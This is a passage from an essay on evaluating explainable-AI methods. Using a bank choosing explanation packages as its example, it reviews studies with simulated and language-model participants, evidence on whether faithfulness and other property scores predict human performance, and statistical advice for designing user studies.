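- In the forbidden-feature task, participants had to say whether the model had used a feature it shouldn't have. Faithful explanations were best. One of the models often relied on the forbidden feature only slightly, and a sparse explanation could leave it out.
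- Stable explanations were best for counterfactual simulation, at least for a model with a clear overall trend and many small ups and downs.
- In forward simulation, faithful and sparse explanations did equally well for the participant with the full sum, but sparse ones were better for the participant with the partial sum.

The result for counterfactual simulation seems to conflict with the furniture experiment, in which an explanation of local behaviour worked best, but the size of the change can explain the difference. Take f = x + 0.5 sin(10x) at x = 0.314. The slope there is −4, so a very small increase in x lowers the output, but raising x by 1 increases the output by about 1.3 because the overall trend is upward. A faithful local explanation therefore leads to a correct prediction for the small change and a wrong one for the large change, while a stable explanation of the overall trend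 does the opposite. The bank would have to know whether its officers will ask about £100 or £10,000 more income before choosing between them.

### Testing the simulations on real participants

Nofshin and colleagues repeated four of the simulated experiments with people. They recruited 287 participants online and kept the 156 who passed a comprehension check. Participants decided, for example, whether an imaginary alien was healthy, using an explanation presented as advice from an "alien researcher". They practised on ten cases and answered 30 more. In the fourth experiment, they did a timed forward simulation task.

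The simulations predicted 17 differences between kinds of explanation. Seven held for all participants and 13 for the top-scoring half. All three predictions for the forbidden-feature task held, so the advantage of faithful explanations there has the best support. None of the five predictions for forward simulation under time pressure held for all participants, so the claim that people short of time do better with sparse explanations depends on results from the top-scoring half.

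The groups, with a median of ten people per condition, were too small for the missing differences to mean much. At that size, an ordinary statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of people. Nofshin and colleagues also point out that no prediction came out reversed, but this is only mildly reassuring because groups this small would often miss a reversal too.

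The figure of 13 out of 17 is harder to trust because the researchers chose the top half of each condition by the same scores they were comparing. If half the participants score 15 and half score 29 with one explanation, and everyone scores 22 with another, the averages are equal. But the top halves score 29 and 22, so the first explanation looks clearly better. Selecting people this way also understates the variation within each group, which makes chance differences seem more certain. The bank couldn't use the result directly either, since it doesn't know in advance which officers will score well. Selecting people by a separate measure, such as their practice scores, would have been more convincing.

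Other choices made the predicted differences easier to find. The researchers used artificial models whose explanations couldn't all be sparse, stable and faithful at the same time. They also chose many test questions that the simulated participant had answered correctly with the best explanation and incorrectly with others. Those choices make sense for testing whether an effect exists, but the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary loan applications.

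The simulated participant may also have been right for the wrong reason. In counterfactual simulation, people given stable explanations often ignored them and worked out the model's behaviour from the practice examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether stable explanations helped people or just distracted them less.

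For now, the bank could use only part of this approach. Nofshin and colleagues knew the formulas of their artificial models and used them to construct the explanations. When they tried to find suitable explanations for an unknown model by random search, the results were too similar to compare. The bank could still run the same simulated participant on the explanations from its four packages.

### Language models as participants

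A language model can read the same instructions and questions as a person, so researchers don't have to train a new agent for every task. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven language models to repeat an experiment first run with people. The human participants had judged either whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Some saw counterfactual explanations and others causal ones. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the system's output and said how confident they felt.

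The two best language models each reproduced six of the nine statistical results. They did best on predictions and worst on confidence. If each match were a coin toss, a model would get six or more about a quarter of the time, so two of the seven models tested could have done this well by chance. The experiment justified further testing of simulated participants but did not show that they work for screening explanations.

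In a much larger test in November 2026, *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley gave adapted versions of five human studies to 14 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. They used rank correlation to compare each model's ranking of the explanations with people's, where 1 means an identical order and −1 means a reversed one.

| What people did in the original study | Items compared | Average correlation |
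|---|---|---|
| Said how likely they were to watch a recommended film | 6 explanations | 0.76 |
| Learned to predict blood alcohol | 3 explanations | 0.71 |
| Classified people's income, with or without AI advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Corrected a model's training data | 3 explanations | 0.57 |
| Rated their willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal | 200 plans | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65. This figure is easy to overrate because three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three items have six possible orders, so a random ranking matches the human one exactly one time in six and has a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. Using 14 models adds less evidence than it seems to, since similar models can make the same mistakes and each study supplied only one human ranking to match. That ranking may also be uncertain. In the blood-alcohol study, people's accuracy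 scores were close, at 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, but Kenny and colleagues treated their order as fixed when calculating intervals.

The film study is better evidence because it had six conditions, though it measured only what people said they would watch. The loan study showed that language models, like people, are less willing to follow advice that requires bigger changes, which is a simpler result than a ranking of explainers.

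Agreement also varied between models and tasks. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.88 over the five studies and Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.31. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order perfectly in the income study but scored −0.5 on correcting training data. A bank that relied on a single language model could easily pick one that agrees poorly with people on its task.

Kenny and colleagues explain how a language model can rank explanations correctly even when its scores are wrong. Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 60% with another, while a language model scores 80% and 78%. The model's errors are 16 and 18 points, and they differ by less than the gap between the human scores, so the order stays the same. If people had scored 64% and 63%, the same errors would have given the model 80% and 81%, reversing the order. Language models are therefore more useful for separating very different explanations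 than for choosing between two similar versions. About 100 simulated responses were enough to settle most of a model's rankings, but more responses don't remove this kind of error, so a settled ranking can still differ from people's.

### When the simulator ignores the explanation

A language model may already know enough about a task to answer without the explanation. *ConSim* (2025) used language models to compare explanations of text classifiers, and presented the results as an approximation that could justify a later study with people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended that work and found that explanations changed the language models' predictions very little.

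The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases by design, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, simulators that saw only the task and the category names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, scored above 70%, so they also predicted at least 40% of its mistakes. In one test, which involved telling apart the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, an explanation that linked dentists to "teeth" led to the same average score as one that linked them to "Scholarship" and "Professor".

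The obvious remedy is to hide the category names behind labels such as "Class 1", but this can let a useless explanation score well. Poché and colleagues tested one that just names the predicted category. It beat every real method because it revealed which label meant "surgeon". They recommend including an explanation like this as a control, using several simulators and choosing tasks that a language model can't already do. The gains from explanations were clearest when the categories were hard to distinguish, such as anger and annoyance.

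Their simulators were fairly small language models without step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models might use explanations better, but they also know more about the task. Kenny and colleagues had this problem with newer models when they tried a second version of the income study, in which participants classified short biographies. The models did so well without help that the researchers left that version out of their main results.

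The bank would have this problem too, because a language model has learned that lenders dislike missed payments and could predict many of the loan model's decisions from that alone. An agent trained from scratch doesn't have this knowledge, which helps the team measure what an explanation adds. Researchers still use such agents. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate one for each explanation method and compares its accuracy with that of an agent that has no explanations.

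Simulated participants can also show effects that people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews experiments across the behavioural sciences and reports that simulated participants tend to exaggerate effects. Depending on the model, they gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If the bank used the size of a simulated difference to decide how many officers to recruit, it would probably recruit too few.

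A safer use of simulated participants is to test a study's wording, since their answers don't have to match those of real people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that generates 50 simulated people with different backgrounds, gives them a draft study and lets the researcher read their reasoning to check whether they understood the questions as intended. Such a test might have caught the misleading definition that Chen and colleagues discovered in the furniture pilots only after real participants had described their strategies.

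## Whether property scores predict how people perform

The bank's team could save a lot of work if it could tell from property scores alone which packages would help its loan officers. This assumes that the scores are related to human performance. In the strong form of the assumption, a higher score means better human performance, so a package that scores 0.85 for faithfulness should help officers more than one that scores 0.80. In the weak form, a very low score rules a package out, but differences among the remaining packages may mean nothing.

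The strong form requires human performance to keep rising with the score, at least over the range in which real packages differ, while the weak form only requires people to do badly when the score is very low. A team that accepts only the weak form can use property evaluation to shorten its list before a study, but not to choose the best candidate.

### Making explanations less correct on purpose

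The most direct evidence comes from Baer and colleagues, who controlled how correct the explanations were instead of comparing explainers that happened to differ in correctness. They generated curves of 200 points by adding a peak for class A, or a valley for class B, to a random wiggle. The added peak or valley was 30 points long and could appear anywhere. The wiggle had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants couldn't easily tell by eye which one determined the class.

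A heatmap over the curve marked the region that supposedly determined the AI's decision, and participants predicted whether the AI would choose class A or class B. There was no real AI. The researchers assigned the classes by the rule, so they knew what a correct explanation would highlight. To make an explanation less correct, they slid the highlighted region sideways. At 85% correctness it covered about 25 of the bump's 30 points, and at 55% about 16. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike, so participants couldn't see which ones were less correct. Even a perfect heatmap showed only where the bump was, and participants had to work out that its direction mattered.

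Each of the 200 participants saw explanations at one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
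| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Average accuracy fell at every step, as the strong form predicts, but some of the drops could be due to chance. Even when a drop isn't statistically significant, it may be real, because the experiment may have been too small to detect it. Baer and colleagues therefore ran two tests on each comparison. They checked whether accuracy was lower with the less correct explanations, and whether they could rule out a drop of at least 10 percentage points (two extra mistakes in 20 predictions).

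| Change in correctness | Drop in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Drop detected? | Drop of 10 or more ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 | −1.7 to 14.8 | No | No |
| 85% to 70% | 8.1 | 1.9 to 14.2 | Yes | No |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 | −3.2 to 7.0 | No | Yes |
| 100% to 70% | 14.6 | 7.0 to 22.2 | Yes | No |
| 100% to 55% | 16.5 | 9.0 to 24.0 | Yes | No |

Going from 100% to 85% may have made no difference, or participants may have given as many as three fewer correct answers out of 20. Baer and colleagues think there is a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, above which small errors do little harm. A steady decline fits the data about as well, since the estimated drop in performance from 100% to 85% is nearly the same as the drop from 85% to 70%.

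The plateau at the lowest correctness levels is also weaker evidence than it looks. People given 70% correct explanations averaged 54.4% accuracy, already close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy could hardly have fallen another 10 points, to 44.4%, unless the explanations had steered them towards the wrong class. On an easier task, where people given 70% correct explanations scored well above chance, the drop to 55% correctness might have lowered their accuracy.

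People learned very little from the bad explanations, so the experiment supports the weak form, at least for this task. It doesn't settle the strong form for packages that are all fairly good, which is where the bank most needs an answer. The bank also couldn't place its packages on this scale, because the percentages measure overlap with a known region, and infidelity or deletion scores can't be converted into them.

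### The people who learned the rule

Few of the 51 people given fully correct explanations scored near the group's average of 69%. Of the 51, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance. When the explanations were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Making the explanations worse reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI at all, rather than lowering everyone's score by a few points.

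Correct explanations were therefore not enough for many participants. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured overlay and not the curve underneath. They may have had trouble with the format, which a correctness score doesn't measure.

Some participants also predicted well without naming the rule. Of the 23 who predicted accurately in the fully correct group, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have learned to use the highlighted region without knowing why it worked, though it is also hard to describe a wiggly line in a sentence or two. Understanding the rule would matter at the bank if officers had to justify their decisions to applicants.

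Every participant received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a 70% correct explanation is better or worse than none. The bank would want to know this before deciding whether a mediocre package is harmless.

### Wrong explanations and long ones

Baer and colleagues describe three earlier experiments with deliberately wrong explanations. In one, people classified birds with an AI's help, and incorrect explanations made them less accurate, especially if they weren't experts. In another, people sorted buildings by architectural style, and wrong explanations made them perform worse both with the AI and later on their own. The third found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. These results also support the weak form, but the experiments measured how well people did the task with the AI, so the harm may have come from misplaced trust rather than from misunderstanding the model.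 They also compared only correct explanations with incorrect ones, so they provide little evidence about the difference between scores of 0.80 and 0.85.

Other researchers have varied the size of an explanation directly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people models that estimated flat prices from either a few features or many. People were better at predicting the output of a small model whose workings they could see. But they were no better at deciding when to follow it, and people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes. Lage and colleagues, in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), varied sets of if-then rules and found that new intermediate concepts slowed people down more than repeated terms did. Sparsity scores usually count features, so they wouldn't reflect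 that difference.

The bank's officers need to catch the loan model's mistakes, and the flat-price result suggests that a package that makes the model easier to predict may not help them do that. The best property depends on the task, as the experiments by Nofshin and colleagues also suggested.

### Counterfactual metrics and people's ratings

Liedeker and colleagues tested the assumption for counterfactual explanations. They chose 85 explanations with a wide range of metric scores from the three datasets described earlier (30 about mushrooms, 30 about obesity and 25 about heart disease). Each of 167 participants rated 12 explanations, so about 24 people rated each one. Participants judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Their answers were so closely related that the researchers also averaged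 them into one quality score.

They compared the ratings with seven metrics. Three were the sparsity, proximity and closeness measures defined earlier, and these were the others:

- Diversity: how independent the changed features are of one another.
- Oracle score: the probability that the model gives the new outcome, multiplied by the probability that a second, separately trained model gives it.
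- Trust score: how much closer the changed record is to training cases with the new outcome than to cases with any other outcome.
- Completeness: how much of the SHAP importance of the top five features belongs to features that the counterfactual changes.

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality (0.307). It accounted for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were weaker than 0.1.

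Results conflicted between datasets. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, diversity, trust score and completeness correlated positively with several ratings (0.37 to 0.52), so diversity had opposite signs in the two datasets. No correlation was significant for heart disease. Testing the datasets separately produced 126 correlations (seven metrics, six outcomes and three datasets), so about six would reach significance by chance even if no metric were related to the ratings.

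Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom explanations, but this depends on how the answers were scored. Answers ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, a negative correlation would mean that people preferred more changes. The direction of the scale affects which explanations people appear to have liked, but not how weak or inconsistent the relationships were.

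Combining the metrics didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with several kinds of statistical model and tested each on explanations it had not seen. On average, every kind of model with a reported figure did worse than predicting the average rating. Their example of a best case used three metrics and accounted for 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. That result could easily be a fluke, since it was the best of 127 attempts on only 25 explanations.

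With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a metric correlated below 0.3 has little practical use anyway. That is fair if the metric is meant to replace people, but a weak metric can still help a little with screening. If a metric had a true correlation of 0.3 with ratings and both followed a bell curve, keeping the better-scoring half of the explanations would raise the average rating by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with almost no extra effort.

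The study used counterfactuals that changed the model's output, so it didn't test the weak form. People might well have rated invalid counterfactuals lower, or they might not have noticed that they were invalid.

### Earlier comparisons of heatmaps

Most of the older evidence comes from studies of image classifiers. Researchers scored existing heatmap methods automatically and checked whether the scores matched how well people performed.

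In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) asked 62 people to say whether faces in photographs were happy or angry, showing them only the pixels that an explainability method ranked highest. They increased the share of visible pixels in steps from 5% to 60%. People did best with Guided Backpropagation and worst with plain gradients. Biessmann and Refiano then gave the model the same partly hidden faces, and its accuracy did not differ clearly between methods.

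Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to decide whether an AI had labelled a photograph correctly. Three automatic heatmap scores correlated poorly with the accuracy of people working with the AI. All three measured whether the heatmap overlapped with a human-drawn box around the object, so they tested plausibility, not faithfulness.

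The largest of these studies, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), did measure faithfulness. It recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 on each of three tasks. Participants studied images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps from one of six methods. They then predicted the model's output for new images without heatmaps. To do this well, they had to have learned something general about the model.

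Explanations helped on two of the three tasks. When the model told huskies from wolves by the background, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps scored 84.1% in the last session, and people who had seen no heatmaps scored 62.9%. Plain gradients were among the worst methods on that task but among the best on a task with two families of leaves. No method helped on the third task, which was telling two species of fox apart. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with a deletion test and found that it had a weak and possibly negative relationship with usefulness. Some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores.

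*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, performance and metrics in one experiment. The 166 participants saw heatmaps from LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups. Grad-CAM most improved people's abilities, such as estimating the classifier's accuracy, but Guided Backpropagation had the best metric scores. Some metrics were associated with people's understanding, but often in the opposite direction from what one would expect.

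### Why the findings differ

Only some of these studies fairly tested whether property scores predict performance, so not all of the apparent failures count against the scores.

One difference is whether the researchers measured performance or opinion. In the experiment with curves, 59% of the people who saw fully correct explanations said they understood how the AI worked. So did 37% of the people who saw 55% correct explanations, although that group performed barely better than chance. When the explanations were fully correct, people's ratings correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy. Otherwise, most of the correlations were close to zero. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports a similar problem in a test with 50 people, who used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, and they were about as likely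 to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A metric that fails to predict ratings, like most of those that Liedeker and colleagues tested, could therefore still predict performance.

Studies can also miss a real relationship because the explainers are too similar or too few. Suppose each extra 0.1 of faithfulness lets officers judge two more applications in every hundred correctly. Explainers scoring 0.80 and 0.85 would then differ by one application in a hundred, which no study of realistic size would detect, while explainers scoring 0.3 and 0.9 would differ by twelve. Nguyen and colleagues had little variation in accuracy to explain. On their main set of photographs, average accuracy was between 72.1% and 73.9% for all three kinds of heatmap, and 72.4% with no heatmap. They had also dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot because the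 heatmaps were too noisy to be useful, so the main study excluded the methods most likely to fail. Colin and colleagues had only six methods per task, and a correlation across six points has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

A further problem is that people can often do image tasks without learning anything about the model. In the face experiment, participants only had to recognise an expression. Guided Backpropagation tends to pick out edges, and a face is easy to recognise from its edges. But Adebayo and colleagues found that the method's heatmaps barely changed when they randomised the network, so people did best with a method that may reveal little about what a model has learned. Nguyen and colleagues included a heatmap from a separate network that marks the most noticeable object without using the classifier being explained. People did about as well with it (72.1%)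 as with Grad-CAM (72.6%).

In such tasks, even a very unfaithful explanation may not hurt people's performance, so the weak form fails too. The weak form holds best when people need information about the model that they can't get from the input or their own knowledge. The bank's officers are an intermediate case, since they know a lot about lending but not how this model scores applicants.

Finally, real explainers differ in several properties at once. For example, each extra 0.1 of faithfulness might raise officers' accuracy by 2 points, while each extra feature on the screen lowers it by half a point. Package A scores 0.9 and shows 12 features, while package B scores 0.7 and shows 3. Compared with B, A gains 4 points from faithfulness and loses 4.5 from length, so its officers are half a point less accurate. A study of the two packages would make faithfulness look harmful even though it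 improves accuracy.

Something similar may explain the negative relationship that Colin and colleagues found. They estimated each heatmap's complexity by its compressed file size, and on the husky task the simplest heatmaps were the most useful. But complexity couldn't explain why every method failed with the foxes. A better predictor was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. A heatmap can show that the model used the ears, but not whether it was detecting pointed ears or round ones. This limit comes from using heatmaps for this kind of task, so a more faithful heatmap wouldn't remove it.

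### Properties first or users first

Researchers draw opposite lessons from this evidence. Some want faithfulness checked without people, because people are bad judges of it. Nauta and colleagues collect several of their arguments. User studies favour simple explanations that match what participants expect, which penalises methods that may reflect the model more accurately. A developer who tunes an explainer to please people may also hide undesirable features of the model, and one of the works they cite describes this as unethical. The bank's officers, for example, would probably like a package that always cited income and missed payments, even if the model was using the applicant's postcode.

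Others argue that a property matters only once someone has shown that it helps people do a task. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who call their version task-grounded objective evaluation, treat the value of stability or sparsity as a hypothesis about a particular task. They would have researchers measure both the property and how well people do the task, and use the property as a stand-in for performance only if the two are related. Without that step, they warn, a metric can be "mathematically precise but practically meaningless". They agree that an explanation usually has to be faithful but don't think that is enough. A heatmap on a mammogram might correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist had already found, yet not help her decide what to do next.

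*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* adds evidence that people want different things from explanations in different situations. The researchers asked 35 XAI experts and 32 crowd workers with investment experience to rate the importance of 12 criteria on a five-point scale. These are some of the combined averages:

| Criterion | Learning what an AI can do | Making a decision with its help | Auditing the model |
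|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Shows how certain the AI is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Compactness | 3.58 | 3.09 | 2.84 |

Faithfulness had the highest average rating across all uses and stood out most for auditing. For making decisions, as at the bank, people rated information about the AI's certainty slightly higher than faithfulness, although computational tests of such information are rare. They rated compactness lowest for decisions, though some developers assume that shortening an explanation improves it.

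A recommended property may even do harm. *"Good" XAI Design*, a Georgia Tech study of 87 members of the public, suggests that contrastivity, which many researchers recommend, may have negative effects overall. The participants valued comprehensibility most. They considered everyday situations, so loan officers might react differently.

Defenders of separate checks can reply that both surveys recorded what people value, which isn't the same as what helps them. People can tell that an explanation is easy to understand, but they usually can't tell whether it is true. These defenders can also point out that task-grounded evaluation can't start without a user study. Such an evaluation would help the bank choose among later versions of a package once a first study had linked a score to officers' decisions, but it couldn't guide that first study.

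The other side can answer that measuring how well people perform avoids much of the bias towards pleasing explanations. In the experiment with curves, a wrong heatmap looked as good as a correct one, but people who saw it made worse predictions. And since faithfulness tests can give conflicting results, checking without people doesn't settle whether an explanation is faithful.

On present evidence, I would use each kind of check for a different decision.

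A very poor faithfulness score is a good reason to drop a package whose explanations are supposed to show officers what the model did. Choosing between two packages that both pass requires evidence about the officers' own task.

The two sides still disagree about unfaithful explanations that help people. Suppose one package highlights whatever is unusual about an applicant, regardless of what the model used, and officers make fewer mistakes with it. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness may not be necessary when someone only wants to know whether to rely on an output. The bank could reasonably keep the package as a decision aid, but it shouldn't tell officers or refused applicants that the highlighted items were the model's reasons.

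## Turning property results into a study design

After the bank's team scores its packages, it has to decide what each officer will see and do. The property results can inform most of these decisions.

| Decision | Useful property results | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Explainers to test | Faithfulness, randomisation tests, similarity between packages | Drop clear failures and near-duplicates |
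| Settings to fix | Stability, sparsity, effect of bins and baselines | Choose settings and store the explanations |
| Task and outcome | Scope, function, completeness | Ask only what a correct explanation can help answer |
| Cases to show | Scores for each application, model confidence | Sample across the full range |
| People to recruit | Intended audience, completeness | Choose experts or lay people, and one package each or several |
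| Training | Assumptions and limits | Teach the limits and test them |
| Controls | Scores of random explanations | Build a control that really is uninformative |
| Predictions | Differences between packages and between cases | Write them down before collecting data |

### Fewer explainers, more people for each

Suppose two of the bank's four packages come in two versions each (LIME with four or five bins, and SHAP with two algorithms), so the team has six candidate explainers. It can recruit 300 people and will give each person one explainer. The outcome is the share of questions a person answers correctly, and its standard deviation among people using the same explainer is 20 percentage points.

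The smallest difference between two explainers that the study can reliably detect is roughly

(a + 0.84) × SD × √(2/n)

where n is the number of people per explainer. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The value of a depends on how strict the significance test is. Comparing every pair of six explainers takes 15 tests, and some could come out significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests.

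| | Six explainers | Three explainers |
|---|---|---|
| People per explainer | 50 | 100 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 15 | 3 |
| Threshold for each two-sided test | 0.33% | 1.67% |
| Value of a | 2.94 | 2.39 |
| Smallest detectable difference | About 15 points | About 9 points |

Most of the improvement comes from the larger groups. With 100 people per explainer, the smallest detectable difference would be about 11 points even at the stricter threshold for 15 tests.

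The risk of screening is that the team wrongly excludes an explainer, never tests it, and so never discovers the mistake. Suppose one explainer is 12 points better than all the others. The study of six has a 53% chance of detecting its lead over any particular rival. The study of three has a 97% chance, but only if the best explainer is still included. Screening therefore improves the team's chances if it keeps the best explainer more than about 54% of the time, and picking three at random would keep it 50% of the time. But if the best explainer leads by 20 points, the study of six would detect the lead 98% of the time, so screening would help only if it almost never excluded the best explainer.

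The team loses little by dropping a near-duplicate or a package that fails the label-shuffling test, but dropping a package because it scored 0.80 for faithfulness when another scored 0.85 is much riskier. The team could also deliberately keep one doubtful package to check its screening.

### When scores vary more than expected

These calculations depend on the standard deviation, which no property score can provide. Baer and colleagues assumed a value of 0.173 for their experiment with curves. That is the standard deviation of scores spread evenly between 35% and 95%, and they considered it conservative. With 50 people per group and one-sided tests at the 5% level, the smallest detectable difference was

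(1.64 + 0.84) × 0.173 × √(2/50) = 0.086

or 8.6 points. The actual standard deviations were 0.237 with fully correct explanations and 0.179 with 85% correct ones, and the two groups differed by 6.6 points. The number of people per group needed to detect that difference is

(1.64 + 0.84)² × (0.237² + 0.179²) / 0.066²

which comes to about 126, two and a half times as many as they had. A new study shouldn't simply aim for 6.6 points, because that estimate is itself uncertain. The bank would do better to decide what improvement would justify buying a package, and plan to detect that.

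Scores in the experiment varied most with the best explanations, so a team that screens out bad explainers may be left with those that produce the most variable scores. If the standard deviation were 0.237 instead of 0.20, the smallest difference that the study of three explainers could detect would rise from about 9 points to about 11.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance threshold, 0.005 or lower. Where a field has no benchmarks, it suggests aiming to detect effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Even at 0.4, a single two-sided comparison would need about 167 people per group, so 300 people would be slightly too few to compare two packages. This standard seems too strict for choosing between packages that cost the same, where a false positive would only lead the bank to prefer one of two equally good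 products. It makes more sense for a public claim that explanations improve lending decisions.

### Which settings to fix

A study tests a package with particular settings, so the team should choose those settings before recruiting anyone. The stability results show which settings need the most care. With LIME, the team can increase the number of altered copies until the main reasons stop changing, but it also has to choose a number of bins and report it.

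A deletion test can help set the length of the explanation. Suppose deleting a package's top three features lowers the probability of refusal by 20 percentage points, deleting the top five lowers it by 26, and deleting the top ten lowers it by 27. The top five features account for nearly all of the effect, so showing ten would mostly add to what officers have to read. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 people in which larger explanations slowed participants down and made them less satisfied.

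It's less clear whether every package should show the same number of features. Showing five in all of them would make it easier to tell whether a difference in results comes from the quality of the attributions. But Colin and colleagues argue that complexity is part of an explanation method, so simplifying some methods for the experiment makes the comparison unfair. The bank is choosing software to install, so it should test each package as officers would use it, with twelve features if the supplier's screen always shows twelve.

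### Which task and outcome to use

The bank wants officers to notice when the loan model is wrong, so the main outcome should be the accuracy of their final decisions. Forward simulation would be a useful second outcome. If officers can predict the model's output well but their decisions don't improve, they probably understand the explanations but can't use them to judge applicants.

The team also has to decide whether to show explanations during the test. Colin and colleagues showed them only during training, so that no method could score well by revealing the model's output. That risk matters less for the bank's main outcome, since officers see the model's recommendation anyway. They would also see the explanation at work, so hiding it would make the test less realistic.

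A study can include both kinds of question. In *CoAX* (2026), participants in each session predicted an AI's decisions for 18 cases with explanations and 18 without, in random order. If the bank used this design for forward simulation, it could learn whether officers had come to understand the model or depended on seeing an explanation each time. Explanations that apply to only one applicant would be unlikely to help officers with the cases shown without explanations, so the team should check completeness before adding those cases.

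If the team also asks officers which package they prefer, it should let them choose none. Sokol and Flach recommend this because people who have to choose a package will do so even if they find every option useless.

### Choosing cases by their properties

An officer might judge 20 applications in a session, and a random sample of 20 could easily miss the cases that a package explains badly. To reduce this risk, Liedeker and colleagues scored every counterfactual explanation on seven metrics and used k-means to group explanations with similar scores. They then sampled from each group in proportion to its size, taking at least one explanation from each.

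Suppose the bank's team sorts 2,000 past applications into four clusters in this way.

| Cluster | Applications | Proportional share of 20 | Number drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, stable explanations | 1,200 | 12 | 12 |
| Accurate, unstable | 550 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Inaccurate, stable | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Inaccurate, unstable | 50 | 0.5 | 1 |

A simple random sample would miss the smallest cluster about 60% of the time. This method always includes it, but one application is too few to show how officers cope with such explanations. The team could instead draw five from each cluster and weight the results. If officers judged 80%, 70%, 60% and 40% of the applications in the four clusters correctly, the unweighted average would be 62.5%. Weighting by each cluster's share of the archive would give about 74%. The team should report the weighted figure as the estimate for ordinary work and use the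 figures for each cluster to see where a package fails.

Every group should see the same applications, but SHAP may explain badly an application that LIME explains well. The team should therefore form the clusters from the scores of all the packages together. Using only one package's scores could produce a good range of cases for that package but an unusually easy or hard set for the others.

Study designers can also consider the model's confidence. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023), 46 people with technical backgrounds studied LIME or SHAP explanations of three flats that a model had classified as cheap. They then answered questions about how the features of two other flats classified as cheap affected the prediction. One flat was far from the model's decision boundary, the point at which its prediction would change,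 and the other was close to it. The average comprehension score for SHAP fell from 8.18 on the far flat to 5.55 on the near one, but the score for LIME didn't fall.

This result comes from a single pair of flats, which may have differed in other ways. Still, people answered about the near flat second, when practice should have made it easier. If the bank showed officers only clear approvals and refusals, it might overestimate how well they understand SHAP. Officers probably need the most help with borderline applications.

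The team also needs enough cases where the model is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) chose cases by the model's confidence and correctness so that its accuracy in the experiment would be 70%. If the bank's model is right about 90% of the time, 20 typical applications would include only about two mistakes, too few to measure how well an officer catches them. Including six mistakes would help, but officers might notice that the model was wrong unusually often and become more suspicious than they are at work. The comparison between packages would still be fair, because every group would face the same mistakes, but the rate at which officers overruled the model wouldn't carry over to normal lending.

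### Whom to recruit

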